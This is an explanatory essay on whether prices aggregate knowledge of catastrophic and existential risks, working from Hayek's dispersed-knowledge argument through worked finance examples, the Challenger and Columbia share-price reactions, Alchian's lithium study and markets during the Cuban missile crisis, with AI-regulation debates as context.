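# Whether Markets Aggregate Knowledge About Catastrophic and Existential Risks

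## Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, and what a price needs in order to carry it

Economists have long argued that market prices combine knowledge scattered among many people, often better than a committee or ministry could. Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist and later a Nobel laureate, gave the argument its best-known form in 1945. He was thinking of ordinary goods, but others have since extended the idea to elections, wars and disasters. Whether it holds for disasters matters a lot, because if share prices, bond yields and insurance premiums already reflect what people know about a danger, then calm markets are evidence that the danger is small.

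Many of the dangers at issue are tail risks, meaning small chances of very large losses, such as a flood that destroys a town or a slump that ruins every bank at once. The most extreme are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People now argue most about extinction caused by AI. Unlike an ordinary catastrophe, extinction would leave no survivors, courts or stock exchanges, so nobody could collect on a winning bet that it would happen.

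### What the price of tin carries

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued against central planning and began by criticizing how economists set up their problem. If one mind had all the facts about resources, techniques and wants, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. But the facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people, so the real problem is how to use knowledge that nobody has as a whole.

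Hayek concedes to the planners that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to use scientific knowledge, by which he means knowledge of general rules, though somebody still has to choose the experts. But the experts lack knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which tramp steamer is about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows of openings that will be gone next week, and someone on a factory floor knows that a machine stands idle. Much of this knowledge is out of date within days, but an economy that ignores it wastes ships, buildings and machines.

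These people can't simply report what they know to the ministry, partly because officials compiling statistics have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances also keep changing. Hayek says goods flow steadily only because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in at once when another fails to deliver. He concludes that the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot".

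That is half a solution, because the man on the spot knows little beyond his own workshop and needs some information about the wider world. Hayek's example is tin. Suppose that a source of tin has disappeared, or that someone has found a new use for tin. The other users don't need to know which of the two has happened, only that tin has become scarcer and that they should use less.

Suppose tin costs $30 a kilo, and a kilo is worth $33 to a toy-maker and $50 to a canning firm. A mine closes, and the few buyers who hear about it rush to stock up, which raises the price to $36. The toy-maker switches to another metal, while the canning firm keeps buying tin. The remaining tin goes to the more valuable use, even though the toy-maker has never heard of the mine. The extra demand makes the other metal slightly more expensive, so its users economize too, and the adjustment spreads to its substitutes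 and to their substitutes. Hayek compares the price system to a few dials that an engineer watches without needing to see the whole machine.

Hayek claims only that price changes move people in the right direction, and he says their adjustments are probably never perfect. The tin price in his example also mainly reflects current scarcity, along with some guesses about the coming months. Reading a share price as an estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore requires a further argument.

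### The case against restricting AI

The MIT economist Acemoglu (2023) observes that people have for decades used Hayek's essay to reject all kinds of regulation, on the grounds that rules about prices or new products interfere with decentralized adaptation. Most recently, they have applied this argument to AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "Hayek's Knowledge Problem overwhelms any centralized economic system" and that actual information is at the edges, with the people closest to the buyer. He adds that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. He lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the bad ideas he opposes, but gives no estimate of the risk.

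Thierer (2023) makes a more careful case in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. His default is "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop and try new things. He opposes the precautionary principle in its legal form, under which developers must get a regulator's approval, or show that a system is harmless, before they release it. He argues that people learn what a technology does by using it, so a rule that stops the trials also stops the learning, and that this loss is hard to see because nobody misses a product that never appeared. He cites nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation as fields where regulation cut the learning short. An earlier essay, *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), takes a similar point from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, that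 someone who must know how a thing will turn out before doing it can't do anything.

Thierer accepts that precaution may suit particular uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, and he wants governments, developers and professional bodies to keep discussing dangers as they appear. He also wants people to reserve the word "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, and objects when critics apply it to social media.

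The Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, has promoted a blunter version by one of its lawyers, Depp. In *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, Depp builds on Hayek and his mentor Ludwig von Mises to argue that ignorance about a new technology is permanent, even with better data or forecasting. The committee's summary says that Depp does not want a regulatory vacuum, but in the opening of the article, as published by the International Center for Law & Economics, Depp denies that government can regulate AI effectively at all.

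This argument has considerable merit. Nobody in 1990 could have written sensible rules for the smartphone, and official forecasters have failed to predict much simpler things. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, which discusses Thierer's position among others, notes that the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, even as the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

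But trial and error works only for people who survive the errors. Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, makes this point in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, with some sympathy for the critics. Toner borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between "dynamism", a world of constant experiment and competition, and "stasis", a world in which people prize control. Postrel's first rule for a dynamic society, that individuals should be free to act on their own knowledge, is thoroughly Hayekian. By that standard, Toner says, several favourite proposals of AI safety advocates favour stasis, including licences for training the most advanced models and a preference for having very few AI projects. Yet an AI catastrophe would end dynamism too, and so might a few people using AI to seize power, and these risks remain even if the proposals are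 bad.

### What the tin market takes for granted

Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* distinguishes Hayek's argument from Mises's. Mises argued that planners lack both information and incentives. Hayek added that even a perfectly motivated planner would lack the information. In Hayek's tin example, the market already gives traders the incentives they need. Buyers who know about the mine profit within weeks by buying early. The price per kilo has one clear meaning. Dealers who misjudge tin lose money and soon find out, and whoever uses up the tin has paid for it.

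A catastrophe may break any of these conditions, so for each market that might carry knowledge of one there are five things to ask:

1. Does anyone hold the relevant knowledge?
2. Can they profit from it before it is too late?
3. Can one read the price as a probability, or does it measure something else?
4. Do mistaken traders find out often enough to learn?
5. Do those who create the risk pay for it?

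A market can combine what people know and cancel out their separate mistakes. If a thousand people estimate a quantity and each is typically off by 10, in unrelated directions, their average will typically be off by about 0.3. But if they are all off by 10 in the same direction, because they read the same newspapers or because nobody has ever seen the thing they are estimating, the average is also off by 10, and trading does not correct the error.

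Knowledge can also be too concentrated for Hayek's argument to work. How a particular AI system behaved in testing is knowledge of time and place, but only a small group of employees may have it, and their contracts and insider dealing law restrict what they can do with it. This does not show that regulators or forecasters would learn it any sooner.

### Who gets paid for finding out

The thought that "the market would have noticed" rests on the efficient market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in a well-known form in 1970. It holds that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can use that information to earn abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond fair pay for the risk. Weaker and stronger versions differ on whether "available" covers only past prices, all public information, or private information as well.

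Suppose a chemical company's shares are worth $100 if its main product is safe and $40 if it isn't, and published studies put the chance that it's unsafe at 10%. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, a share should cost 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $40 = $94. If it trades at $98, anyone who has read the studies can borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later for less. This is called short selling, and here the seller can expect to make $4 a share. The selling pushes the price down until that gain disappears, and the price has already moved by the time an ordinary investor reads the studies.

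The efficient market hypothesis rules out easy profits, but it doesn't require prices to reflect information that no one can profit from. A market could therefore satisfy the hypothesis perfectly while its prices contained no information about human extinction.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that, even in ordinary cases, prices can't reveal everything if the research behind them costs money. Suppose finding out the truth about the chemical takes $50,000 of laboratory work, and a trader can deal in 20,000 shares before her own trades move the price. She makes $80,000 if the price is wrong by $4 a share, which justifies the research, but only $20,000 if it is wrong by $1, which doesn't. If the price already revealed everything, she and everyone else could learn the answer from it without doing the research. Then nobody would do the research, and there would be nothing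 for the price to reveal. In this example the price can stay wrong by up to $2.50 a share, the point at which trading profits just cover the research.

Research into tail risks is much less profitable. Suppose the laboratory work would show that the chance of the bad outcome is 1 in 1,000, when everybody assumes it is 1 in 10,000. Correcting that tenfold error changes the value of the share by only 5.4 cents, so the trader makes $1,080 on 20,000 shares, which is too little to pay for the chemists.

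A more specialized contract would help her. One that paid $60 only in the bad outcome would sell for 0.6 cents when it was worth 6 cents. Buying about 926,000 of them, for under $6,000, would on average cover the cost of the research. But the seller would owe her nearly $56 million if the bad outcome happened, so she would have to find a seller who would still be solvent then.

A long wait can also make a correct trade unprofitable. A short seller who is sure that a $100 share is worth only $94 stands to gain $6, but if she pays 1% a year to borrow the share and the truth takes eight years to come out, she pays about $8 in fees and loses about $2. People who trade on knowledge of slow or distant dangers face this problem in any market. Extinction is the extreme case, because no one would be alive to collect the profit.

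### Reading a chance off a price

Imagine a contract that trades at 5 cents and pays $1 if a certain disaster happens within a year, and nothing otherwise. If the contract were on a horse race, the price would mean that traders put the chance at about 5%. Their estimate for the disaster may be very different, because the dollar would be paid in a world that the disaster has changed.

Most people would rather have an extra dollar when they are poor than when they are rich. If the disaster makes everybody poorer, a dollar that arrives just then is worth more than an ordinary dollar, and people will pay extra for it, as they do with fire insurance. The probability that one reads directly off the price, the risk-neutral probability, mixes the two things together: how likely the event is, and how much a dollar is worth to people if it happens. Write p for the real chance and m for the worth of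 a dollar in the disaster relative to a dollar otherwise. Leaving interest aside, the price q of the contract is

q = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

With m = 1 the price equals the chance. With other values it can land almost anywhere, as a few cases show.

| Worth of a dollar in the disaster (m) | Price when the real chance is 5% | Real chance behind a price of 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 cents | 2.6% |
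| 1 | 5 cents | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1 cent | 21% |
| 0 | 0 cents | no chance yields this price |

Financial crises belong near the top of the table, where prices overstate the danger. Lower down are events after which money has little use, for example because the exchange has closed or the buyer is probably dead. At the bottom are events that leave nobody alive to spend a dollar, so the price is zero whether the chance is one in a billion or one in two.

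So a low price for a very bad event has at least two readings. Telling them apart requires a separate estimate of m, and for events without precedent, m is about as hard to estimate as p. Comparing prices over time is safer. If m stays roughly the same and isn't zero, a price that doubles in a week means traders have become more worried.

### Learning, and paying

Markets improve partly by removing people who judge badly. A tin dealer who keeps misjudging tin runs out of money and stops influencing the price. With tail risks, this happens too rarely to help much. Suppose one insurer thinks a disaster has a 1% chance each year, another thinks 0.1%, and twenty years pass without one. The first would have given that outcome a chance of about 82% and the second 98%, so the record barely favours either. Meanwhile, the second has charged about a tenth as much and has probably taken most of the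 customers, even if the first insurer's estimate was correct.

Nobody can learn about extinction from a series of past losses, but humanity does have a long record of survival. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* uses that record to estimate the natural risk. If natural causes had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, about the age of our species, would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or less than 2%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. This reasoning depends on the length of the record. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eight decades and powerful AI for far less, so past survival is weak evidence about the risk from either.

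Prices also leave out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to a transaction. Suppose an AI company expects to make $10 billion from releasing a system that has a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the shareholders' own expected loss is only $1 billion, because the company is worth $100 billion and they can't lose more than that. They come out $9 billion ahead in expectation, so an efficient stock market would add $9 billion to the company's value on news of the release. The other $19 billion of expected damage falls on other people, so the share price doesn't reflect it.

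Andreessen's manifesto suggests a reply. It cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates. On that figure, $10 billion of profit would come with $490 billion of benefits to everyone else, and the release would be worthwhile even after subtracting the harm from the accident. The objection is fair, and regulators who look only at the damage will make bad decisions. But it also implies that the share price leaves out most of the good as well as most of the harm, so anyone who wants to know whether the release is worthwhile has to estimate both some other way. Nordhaus's average over past inventions is a poor guide to an invention that might kill its customers.

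### Prices that nobody acts on

A market can fail to prevent a disaster in two different ways. The price may carry no information about the danger, or it may carry that information but the people who could prevent the disaster have no reason to act on it.

A high tin price both signals that tin is scarce and gives a toy-maker a reason to use less of it. But even if a contract on a laboratory accident correctly trades at 10 cents, the laboratory might carry on as before because outsiders would bear most of the loss. More accurate prices wouldn't help there, though making the laboratory liable might. Information can fail to prevent harm under central planning too. Acemoglu writes that in the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, Stalin had sufficient information and used it to extract as much grain as he could.

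A price is also harder to interpret when people may act on it. Suppose traders learn of a crack in a dam and bid up to 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the dam collapses. The authorities see the price and repair the dam, which cuts the chance of collapse to 1%. The traders who knew about the crack lose nearly all their money, so they may not trade on such information again. Or they may foresee the repair and never bid the price up. A low price can therefore mean that there is no danger, or that traders trust someone to deal with it. Likewise, if investors are calm about AI because they expect governments and laboratories to take precautions, their calm is no evidence that the precautions are unnecessary.

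### Other ways of using scattered knowledge

None of this makes the case for central planning, because markets are only one kind of decentralized order. Hayek says the problem he describes also arises with language and most of our cultural inheritance. Acemoglu reads the 1945 essay as a case for decentralization in general, and argues that keeping AI decentralized may now require regulation, since a few very large companies are centralizing information. Toner lists measures that fit Postrel's rules, and none involves prices: transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, outside auditors, and openly available models that anyone can test (with some caution before releasing the most advanced).

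Science and open debate also draw on knowledge that no single authority has. They reward people mostly with reputation, so a researcher can gain from warning about a disaster that would have left every trader unpaid. They are slow and have their own fashions and blind spots, but they pass on reasons, which a price leaves out. Hayek thought this omission a great merit, and for tin it is, because the toy-maker doesn't need to know what happened at the mine. Someone trying to prevent an explosion does need the reasons. If the price of a disaster contract doubles overnight, an engineer learns that somebody is worried, but not which part to inspect.

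## The Challenger explosion of 1986: share prices find the faulty supplier

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Four large listed companies had built or serviced most of the shuttle, and by the close of trading that day one of them, Morton Thiokol, had fallen far more than the other three. In June a presidential commission blamed a part that Thiokol had supplied. This is probably the best case for the view that share prices gather scattered knowledge about disasters.

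*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) reconstructs the day from trading records. The shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m., and the Dow Jones news wire carried the story at 11:47. So many people then tried to sell Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it at 11:52. The next trade was at 12:36 on Nasdaq, another exchange, and trading resumed in New York at 12:44. The first three columns of figures show the change since 11:30.

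| Company | Supplied | Noon | 12:36 p.m. | 1:00 p.m. | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | halted | −6.0% | −7.7% | −11.9% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −5.8% | −4.8% | −4.8% | −2.1% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −3.2% | −8.1% | −6.7% | −3.3% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −5.8% | −1.8% | −4.3% | −2.5% |

Thiokol's fall was more than six times the standard deviation of its daily returns over the previous three months, while none of the other three companies' falls reached twice theirs. About 1.7 million Thiokol shares traded that day, compared with a normal 100,000. Thiokol's price stayed down over the next two months, while the other three matched or beat the wider market.

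Maloney and Mulherin conclude that traders identified the company at fault within minutes. Their evidence is that the other three stocks still had buyers while Thiokol had hardly any. The prices support this less clearly. When Thiokol resumed trading, the fuel tank's maker had fallen further, and at one o'clock the two companies' losses were only a percentage point apart. The gap widened during the afternoon, which is still very fast.

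Thiokol's shareholders lost about $200 million that day, close to what the accident eventually cost the company. Thiokol paid $7 million to the astronauts' families, forfeited $10 million to NASA and did $409 million of repair work at no profit. It also dropped out of the bidding for a $1.5 billion contract to build the next boosters. At the 10% profit margin that Maloney and Mulherin assume, these losses total about $207 million. The match is partly luck, since nearly three quarters of that sum is undiscounted profit on the booster contract, which Thiokol gave up on in 1988 and might not have won anyway. But analysts at four brokerages called the fall in the share price an overreaction, and the market's estimate seems to have been more accurate than their judgment.

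To find out who brought the knowledge to the market, Maloney and Mulherin searched the trades that company insiders had reported. They found none in Thiokol that day. The closest in time was a divisional officer's sale of 5,000 shares four weeks later. However, the law didn't require the engineers and junior managers who knew most to report their trades. Trading on the knowledge also made little money. Together, everyone who sold Thiokol between the explosion and the halt avoided about $114,000 of losses. A trader who bought the other three stocks as they fell and sold at the close would have made 0.5%, on a day when the Dow Jones index rose 1.1%. Floor traders may have got the knowledge by telephoning people who knew about rockets.

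### An afternoon against four months

The day after the explosion, the *New York Times* reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank. By 3 February it was reporting that Thiokol faced the closest scrutiny, so traders were ahead of the press by about six days. On 11 February the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission investigating the accident, showed in public that the rubber of the booster's seals loses its springiness in the cold. The commission, led by the former Secretary of State William Rogers, reported on 9 June, more than four months after the explosion.

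Thiokol's share price could at most help engineers narrow the search to one of four companies. The Rogers Commission had the harder task of finding the part that failed. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to the seals in one joint, between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster. Investigators recovered the engines from the seabed, re-examined x-rays of the fuel tank and checked the flight data, ruling out the other components one at a time.

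### Blame, or dependence on the shuttle?

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005) in *Crowds and market caps*, suggested that Thiokol's shares fell because any long grounding of the shuttle would hurt a rocket specialist more than three big diversified companies, whoever was at fault. James Surowiecki, who had told the Challenger story in *The Wisdom of Crowds*, replied in the comments that Thiokol also made salt, chemicals and airbags. Maloney and Mulherin found that Thiokol got 18% of its sales from NASA, while the others got between 9% and 12%. They estimated that this dependence alone would explain a fall of about 4.5%.

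The Information Transfer Economics blog post *Efficient markets and challenger* (2016) simulates a single shock that hits all four companies at once. Thiokol falls most in the simulation too, but only because its assumed reaction is about three times as strong as Lockheed's. That ratio comes from average daily returns over the previous three months, which were 0.21% for Thiokol and 0.07% for Lockheed. With daily swings of nearly 2%, an average over some 60 trading days is uncertain by more than 0.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be noise.

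A more serious problem is that the booster maker also fell the most after the loss of a second shuttle, when the boosters were not at fault. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on Saturday 1 February 2003. By then the booster maker was a division of Alliant Techsystems. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, a broadcaster in Utah, Alliant's shares fell 11.6% on Monday, and the company got about 18% of its revenue from the shuttle. Both figures are almost the same as Thiokol's in 1986. Investigators already suspected foam from the fuel tank, which Lockheed Martin supplied, but Lockheed's shares fell only 2.9%.

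*Shuttle disaster affects aerospace stocks* (2003) mentions that an investment bank had downgraded Alliant that day, though it did so because of the accident. Surowiecki conceded that the market had got Columbia wrong, and thought that traders had remembered 1986 and followed one another. In the traders' partial defence, Lockheed got less than 3% of its revenue from the shuttle, so even certainty that it was at fault need not have moved its shares much. Its shares fell about 1.1% for each percentage point of revenue at stake, against 0.6% for Alliant. But large companies' shares sometimes fall 3% for no particular reason, so this is weak evidence that anyone had identified the foam as the cause.

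The Columbia disaster undermines the 4.5% estimate, because shares in a booster maker equally dependent on NASA fell nearly 12% even though it was not to blame. Traders in 1986 probably did suspect the boosters, but they may have been relying on little more than the television pictures, in which the boosters were the biggest and most fiery objects.

### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, had tried something similar three decades earlier. He wanted to know which metal went into the hydrogen bomb the United States was about to test, and RAND's physicists wouldn't tell him. So he followed the share prices of companies that produced the likely candidates, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares were soaring, and lithium was the correct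 metal. By his own account, he circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks" in January 1954 and was told to withdraw it two days later.

The memo no longer exists, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the exercise with prices from old newspapers. Lithium Corporation's shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 just before the test on 1 March 1954, and rose another 48% in the next three weeks. They gained 461% over the year, while shares in the three companies Newhard compared it with gained between 61% and 64%.

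These figures don't fit Alchian's recollection that the price went from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. The price ended December at barely $5 and passed $13 only in late March, after the test. Lithium wasn't much of a secret by then either. *Popular Science* had speculated about it in 1952, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called it "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb" and named Lithium Corporation as one of three producers. Investors could have got the idea from the newspaper from late January onwards, though Newhard takes the rise before the test as a sign of inside information.

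That leaves the smaller rise in late 1953, from a low of $3.50 in September. In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) compared the stock's returns in those months with its average for January to July, and found that they were unusually high from mid-November to mid-December. This result weakens if the comparison period ends a month earlier, and mostly disappears if the comparison also includes the rest of 1954. Although Alchian identified the right metal, the price may have been rising for another reason. On 30 November the company reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year before, and most lithium at the time went into things like grease and ceramics.

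People remember both stories because the market turned out to be right. A market that picked one of four suspects at random would be right a quarter of the time, and over ten disasters it would have a 94% chance of at least one success for someone to write up. The best argument against luck is that Thiokol's shares fell much too far for an ordinary fluctuation. That rules out one kind of luck, but Fisch, Gelbach and Klick (2018) point out in *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* that such tests show only that a price change was unusual, not that it was rational. Maloney and Mulherin also cite earlier work by Mitchell and Maloney on airline crashes, in which share prices again seemed to reflect who was at fault. A set of crashes is better evidence than one shuttle disaster, though traders were still judging something that had already happened.

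### The night before the launch

Some people knew about the danger beforehand. The Rogers Commission found that NASA engineers had objected to the design of the joint since 1977. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol engineers in Utah heard that the temperature might drop to 18°F overnight. That evening they advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice after a private discussion, in which one of them asked the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objections, and the Commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

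None of this showed up in the share price. Maloney and Mulherin found no short selling of Thiokol before the launch that morning, and no unusual trading around earlier launches. The stock was up slightly just before liftoff. Yet the problem wasn't entirely confidential, since Thiokol had asked for help with its seals at an engineering conference the previous October.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Thiokol traded at about $37 and lost about $4.40 a share in the disaster. At the time, share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, so the chance of an explosion had to be nearly 3% to lower the price by even one step. A commenter on John Q's post recalls Feynman's finding that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 and top managers at 1 in 100,000. The gap between those estimates was worth about 4 cents a share on a single launch and about 40 cents over ten,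 which is less than Thiokol's shares moved on a typical day.

Knowing about the faulty seals was worth far more after the explosion than before it. Suppose that outsiders gave each of the four companies a 0.5% chance of destroying the shuttle, and that an engineer who knew about the seals put Thiokol's at 3%. Before the launch, her knowledge was worth 11 cents a share. After the explosion, outsiders would give Thiokol a 25% chance of being the culprit, and she would give it 67%. If being at fault cost the company an extra 7.4% of its value, as Maloney and Mulherin's figures imply, her knowledge was now worth about $1.14 a share, ten times as much. Traders explaining the disaster only had to choose among four companies, whereas predicting it would have meant picking out one bad launch when every previous shuttle had returned safely.

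Even an engineer who was sure of the danger had little reason to trade. If she thought the chance of an explosion was 1 in 5 and sold 1,000 borrowed shares, she could expect to make about $880. She would also be breaking the law and betting on the deaths of people she might still save. Arguing against the launch made far more sense, and Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson did so. But when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, because he had no data beyond what he had already shown. Staff who know of dangers inside AI laboratories are in much the same position as the engineers, with far more reason to object than to trade.

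Surowiecki proposes that organizations run their own markets, because hierarchies tend to reward the forecasts that bosses want to hear. Such a market might have helped at Thiokol. About ten engineers took part in the private discussion, and by Boisjoly's account none of them spoke in favour of launching. Anonymous bets on the seals could have conveyed their view to NASA without going through the managers, if someone there had been watching the price.

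### Why this was an easy case

Challenger was an unusually simple case, even for assigning blame. The exchange stayed open, and traders survived to spend their profits. All four suspects were listed companies, and Thiokol was small enough for the boosters to matter to its share price. Newhard had to leave Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont out of the lithium exercise because they were too big and diversified for one metal to visibly affect their share prices. Sellers also didn't have to wait long to be proved right, since the price fell within the hour and the commission confirmed the cause in June.

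Above all, the company that caused the disaster also lost money from it. Only $17 million of Thiokol's estimated $207 million loss was payments to the families and to NASA. Nearly all the rest was lost profit on work for NASA, which Thiokol had badly let down but still depended on as a customer. If the booster had killed strangers who bought nothing from the company, much of the harm would have been an externality, and the shares might have fallen far less.

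## Nuclear war and share prices in the Cuban missile crisis

Traders after the Challenger explosion were estimating the financial effects of an accident that had already happened, whereas investors in October 1962 had to consider a war that might start within days and might kill them. American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. On the evening of Monday 22 October, President John F. Kennedy announced the discovery on television, ordered a naval blockade, and said he would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed the following Sunday to withdraw the missiles.

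Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, follow share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico through the crisis. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, a doctoral dissertation, looks at individual American companies. The main moves were these:

| Date | News | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 22 October | Rumours by day, Kennedy's speech after the close | US shares plunge early, then rally |
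| Tuesday 23 October | First trading after the speech | US −2.67%, Canada −1.78%, Mexico up |
| Wednesday 24 October | Khrushchev writes to the philosopher Bertrand Russell that he won't act rashly | US shares rebound late in the day |
| Monday 29 October | First trading after Khrushchev backs down | A long rise begins in all three countries |

American shares had dropped 6.68% on 28 May that year, a fall that nobody has convincingly explained. Canadian shares fell further on eleven days between 1960 and 1965 than on their worst day of the crisis. Burdekin and Siklos quote a *Financial Times* writer's estimate that the American market fell about 7% in all during the crisis and had mostly recovered by the time Khrushchev backed down.

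Time magazine reported that shares also fell in London, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Johannesburg, while futures prices rose for sugar, grains, copper, rubber and cotton. Speculators were betting on wartime shortages, which makes sense only for people who expect to survive and collect the profits.

Burdekin and Siklos argue that the crisis affected shares more than the headline figures suggest. In one of their models, it lowered American returns by about 0.4 percentage points a day, though simpler regressions showed no significant effect in any of the three countries. They emphasize their finding that uncertainty sharply lowered returns on the worst trading days. But they measure uncertainty by the kurtosis of three days' returns, a statistic meant to show how common extreme values are. By the usual formula, the kurtosis of any three numbers that aren't all the same is 1.5, so it is unclear what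 they measured.

People who have studied the crisis put the danger far higher than these price moves suggest. According to the Harvard Gazette (2007), historians estimate the odds of war at between one in three and even, with about 100 million deaths. Writers often attribute the same odds to Kennedy. On 26 October he privately doubted that diplomacy would succeed, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later said that only luck had prevented nuclear war.

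If a nuclear war would have made shares worthless, and investors valued a dollar equally with or without a war, a 2.67% fall means that they raised their estimate of the chance of war by less than three percentage points. Even a 7% fall means a rise of only seven points. So either investors disagreed with the historians, or share prices were a poor measure of the danger.

### Perhaps investors thought war unlikely

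The economist Lars Christensen treats share prices as a reliable guide to the danger in *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014), a post on the blog The Market Monetarist. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended the thirteen days of the crisis about where it began. Christensen thinks this suggests that the world may not have been on the brink of nuclear war at all.

Some well-informed people were calmer than the public. According to an article in Smithsonian Magazine (2002), the news terrified Americans for six days but was rather less frightening to people trained to interpret messages between Washington and Moscow. Investors had also had months to get used to possible trouble over Cuba. In Finer's model of the market, shares lose about 4.6% when relations go from good to tense, and only about another 2.6% when a crisis breaks out.

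But investors didn't know how dangerous things were. The historian Ferguson (2008) points out that the public didn't know that American bombers and missiles were on the highest alert short of general war, or that Kennedy was leaning towards an invasion. Kennedy didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Finer mentions a Soviet submarine captain who thought he was under attack and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. This was dispersed knowledge in Hayek's sense, but it was held by soldiers, sailors and officials under orders of secrecy, few of whom could have traded on it.

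Ferguson still finds the small price moves remarkable, because any well-informed American knew how destructive the two arsenals had become. Government controls explain part of the calm, though American share prices were not subject to them. Investors in London switched into gold, but central banks were holding down its price, and European capital controls made it hard to move money between currencies.

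### Selling only helps a seller who survives

Another explanation is that investors were frightened but saw no point in selling. In *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017), reprinted by the Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that calm markets are no great comfort, because sellers would have nowhere safe to put their money. An investor who expects IBM to cut its dividend can sell IBM and buy something else, but one who expects a nuclear war can't rely on bonds, land or even cash. The remaining option is to spend everything now, but each extra purchase brings less pleasure, and if the war doesn't come, the investor's life savings are gone.

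The blog post *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* (2017) reproduces a story by the Wall Street trader Art Cashin. During the crisis Cashin, then very young, heard a rumour that the missiles were flying and tried to sell. An older trader told him he should have bought, because if the rumour was true "the trade will never clear". Suppose the rumour cuts a share from $100 to $90. Someone who buys at $90 makes $10 if the rumour is false, and if it is true he is dead and could not have used the money anyway. With enough such buyers, the price would hardly fall.

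*The Economist* similarly wrote that week that most investors had "sat tight", since their forecasts would have mattered little even if they turned out right. Ferguson quotes this passage and thinks it makes the central point. The investment strategist Peter Berezin goes further, advising investors largely to ignore existential risk when choosing a portfolio. A commentary in the *Daily Maverick* disagrees, arguing that shares would be a bad buy if investors had badly underestimated the chance of nuclear war. Which view is right depends on whether anything would be worth owning after a nuclear war.

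A post on Econlib (2017) supports Tabarrok's conclusion but states the argument more usefully. Share prices fall when people value shares less relative to other things. If a disaster would destroy everything, there is no obvious reason for one asset to lose value against another.

### Why the chance of extinction cancels out

This can be proved with the stochastic discount factor, M, which finance theory uses to price every asset. M is the value today of one more unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. As with the disaster contract earlier, it is higher in states where people are poorer and zero in states where nobody is alive. If an asset pays Y at some future date, its price today is the average of M × Y over all the states that might occur.

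Let p be the chance that humanity dies out before that date, and take two assets, A and B, which both pay out then and at no other time. The states without people contribute nothing to either price, so

price of A = (1 − p) × average of M × A, given survival

price of B = (1 − p) × average of M × B, given survival

Dividing the first line by the second cancels (1 − p), the only term that contains the chance of extinction, so the ratio of the two prices depends only on what investors believe about the worlds in which people survive. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a study of bond yields, gives the formal version.

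Suppose a share and a bond each make a single payment in a year. If humanity survives, the year is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good year the share pays $120, and an extra dollar then is worth 80 cents today. In a bad year it pays $80, and an extra dollar then is worth $1.10 today. The bond pays $100 either way.

| Chance of extinction | Share | Bond | Share price ÷ bond price |
|---|---|---|---|
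| 1% | $91.08 | $94.05 | 0.968 |
| 20% | $73.60 | $76.00 | 0.968 |

Extinction has become twenty times as likely, and an investor who watches only whether shares are doing better than bonds sees no change.

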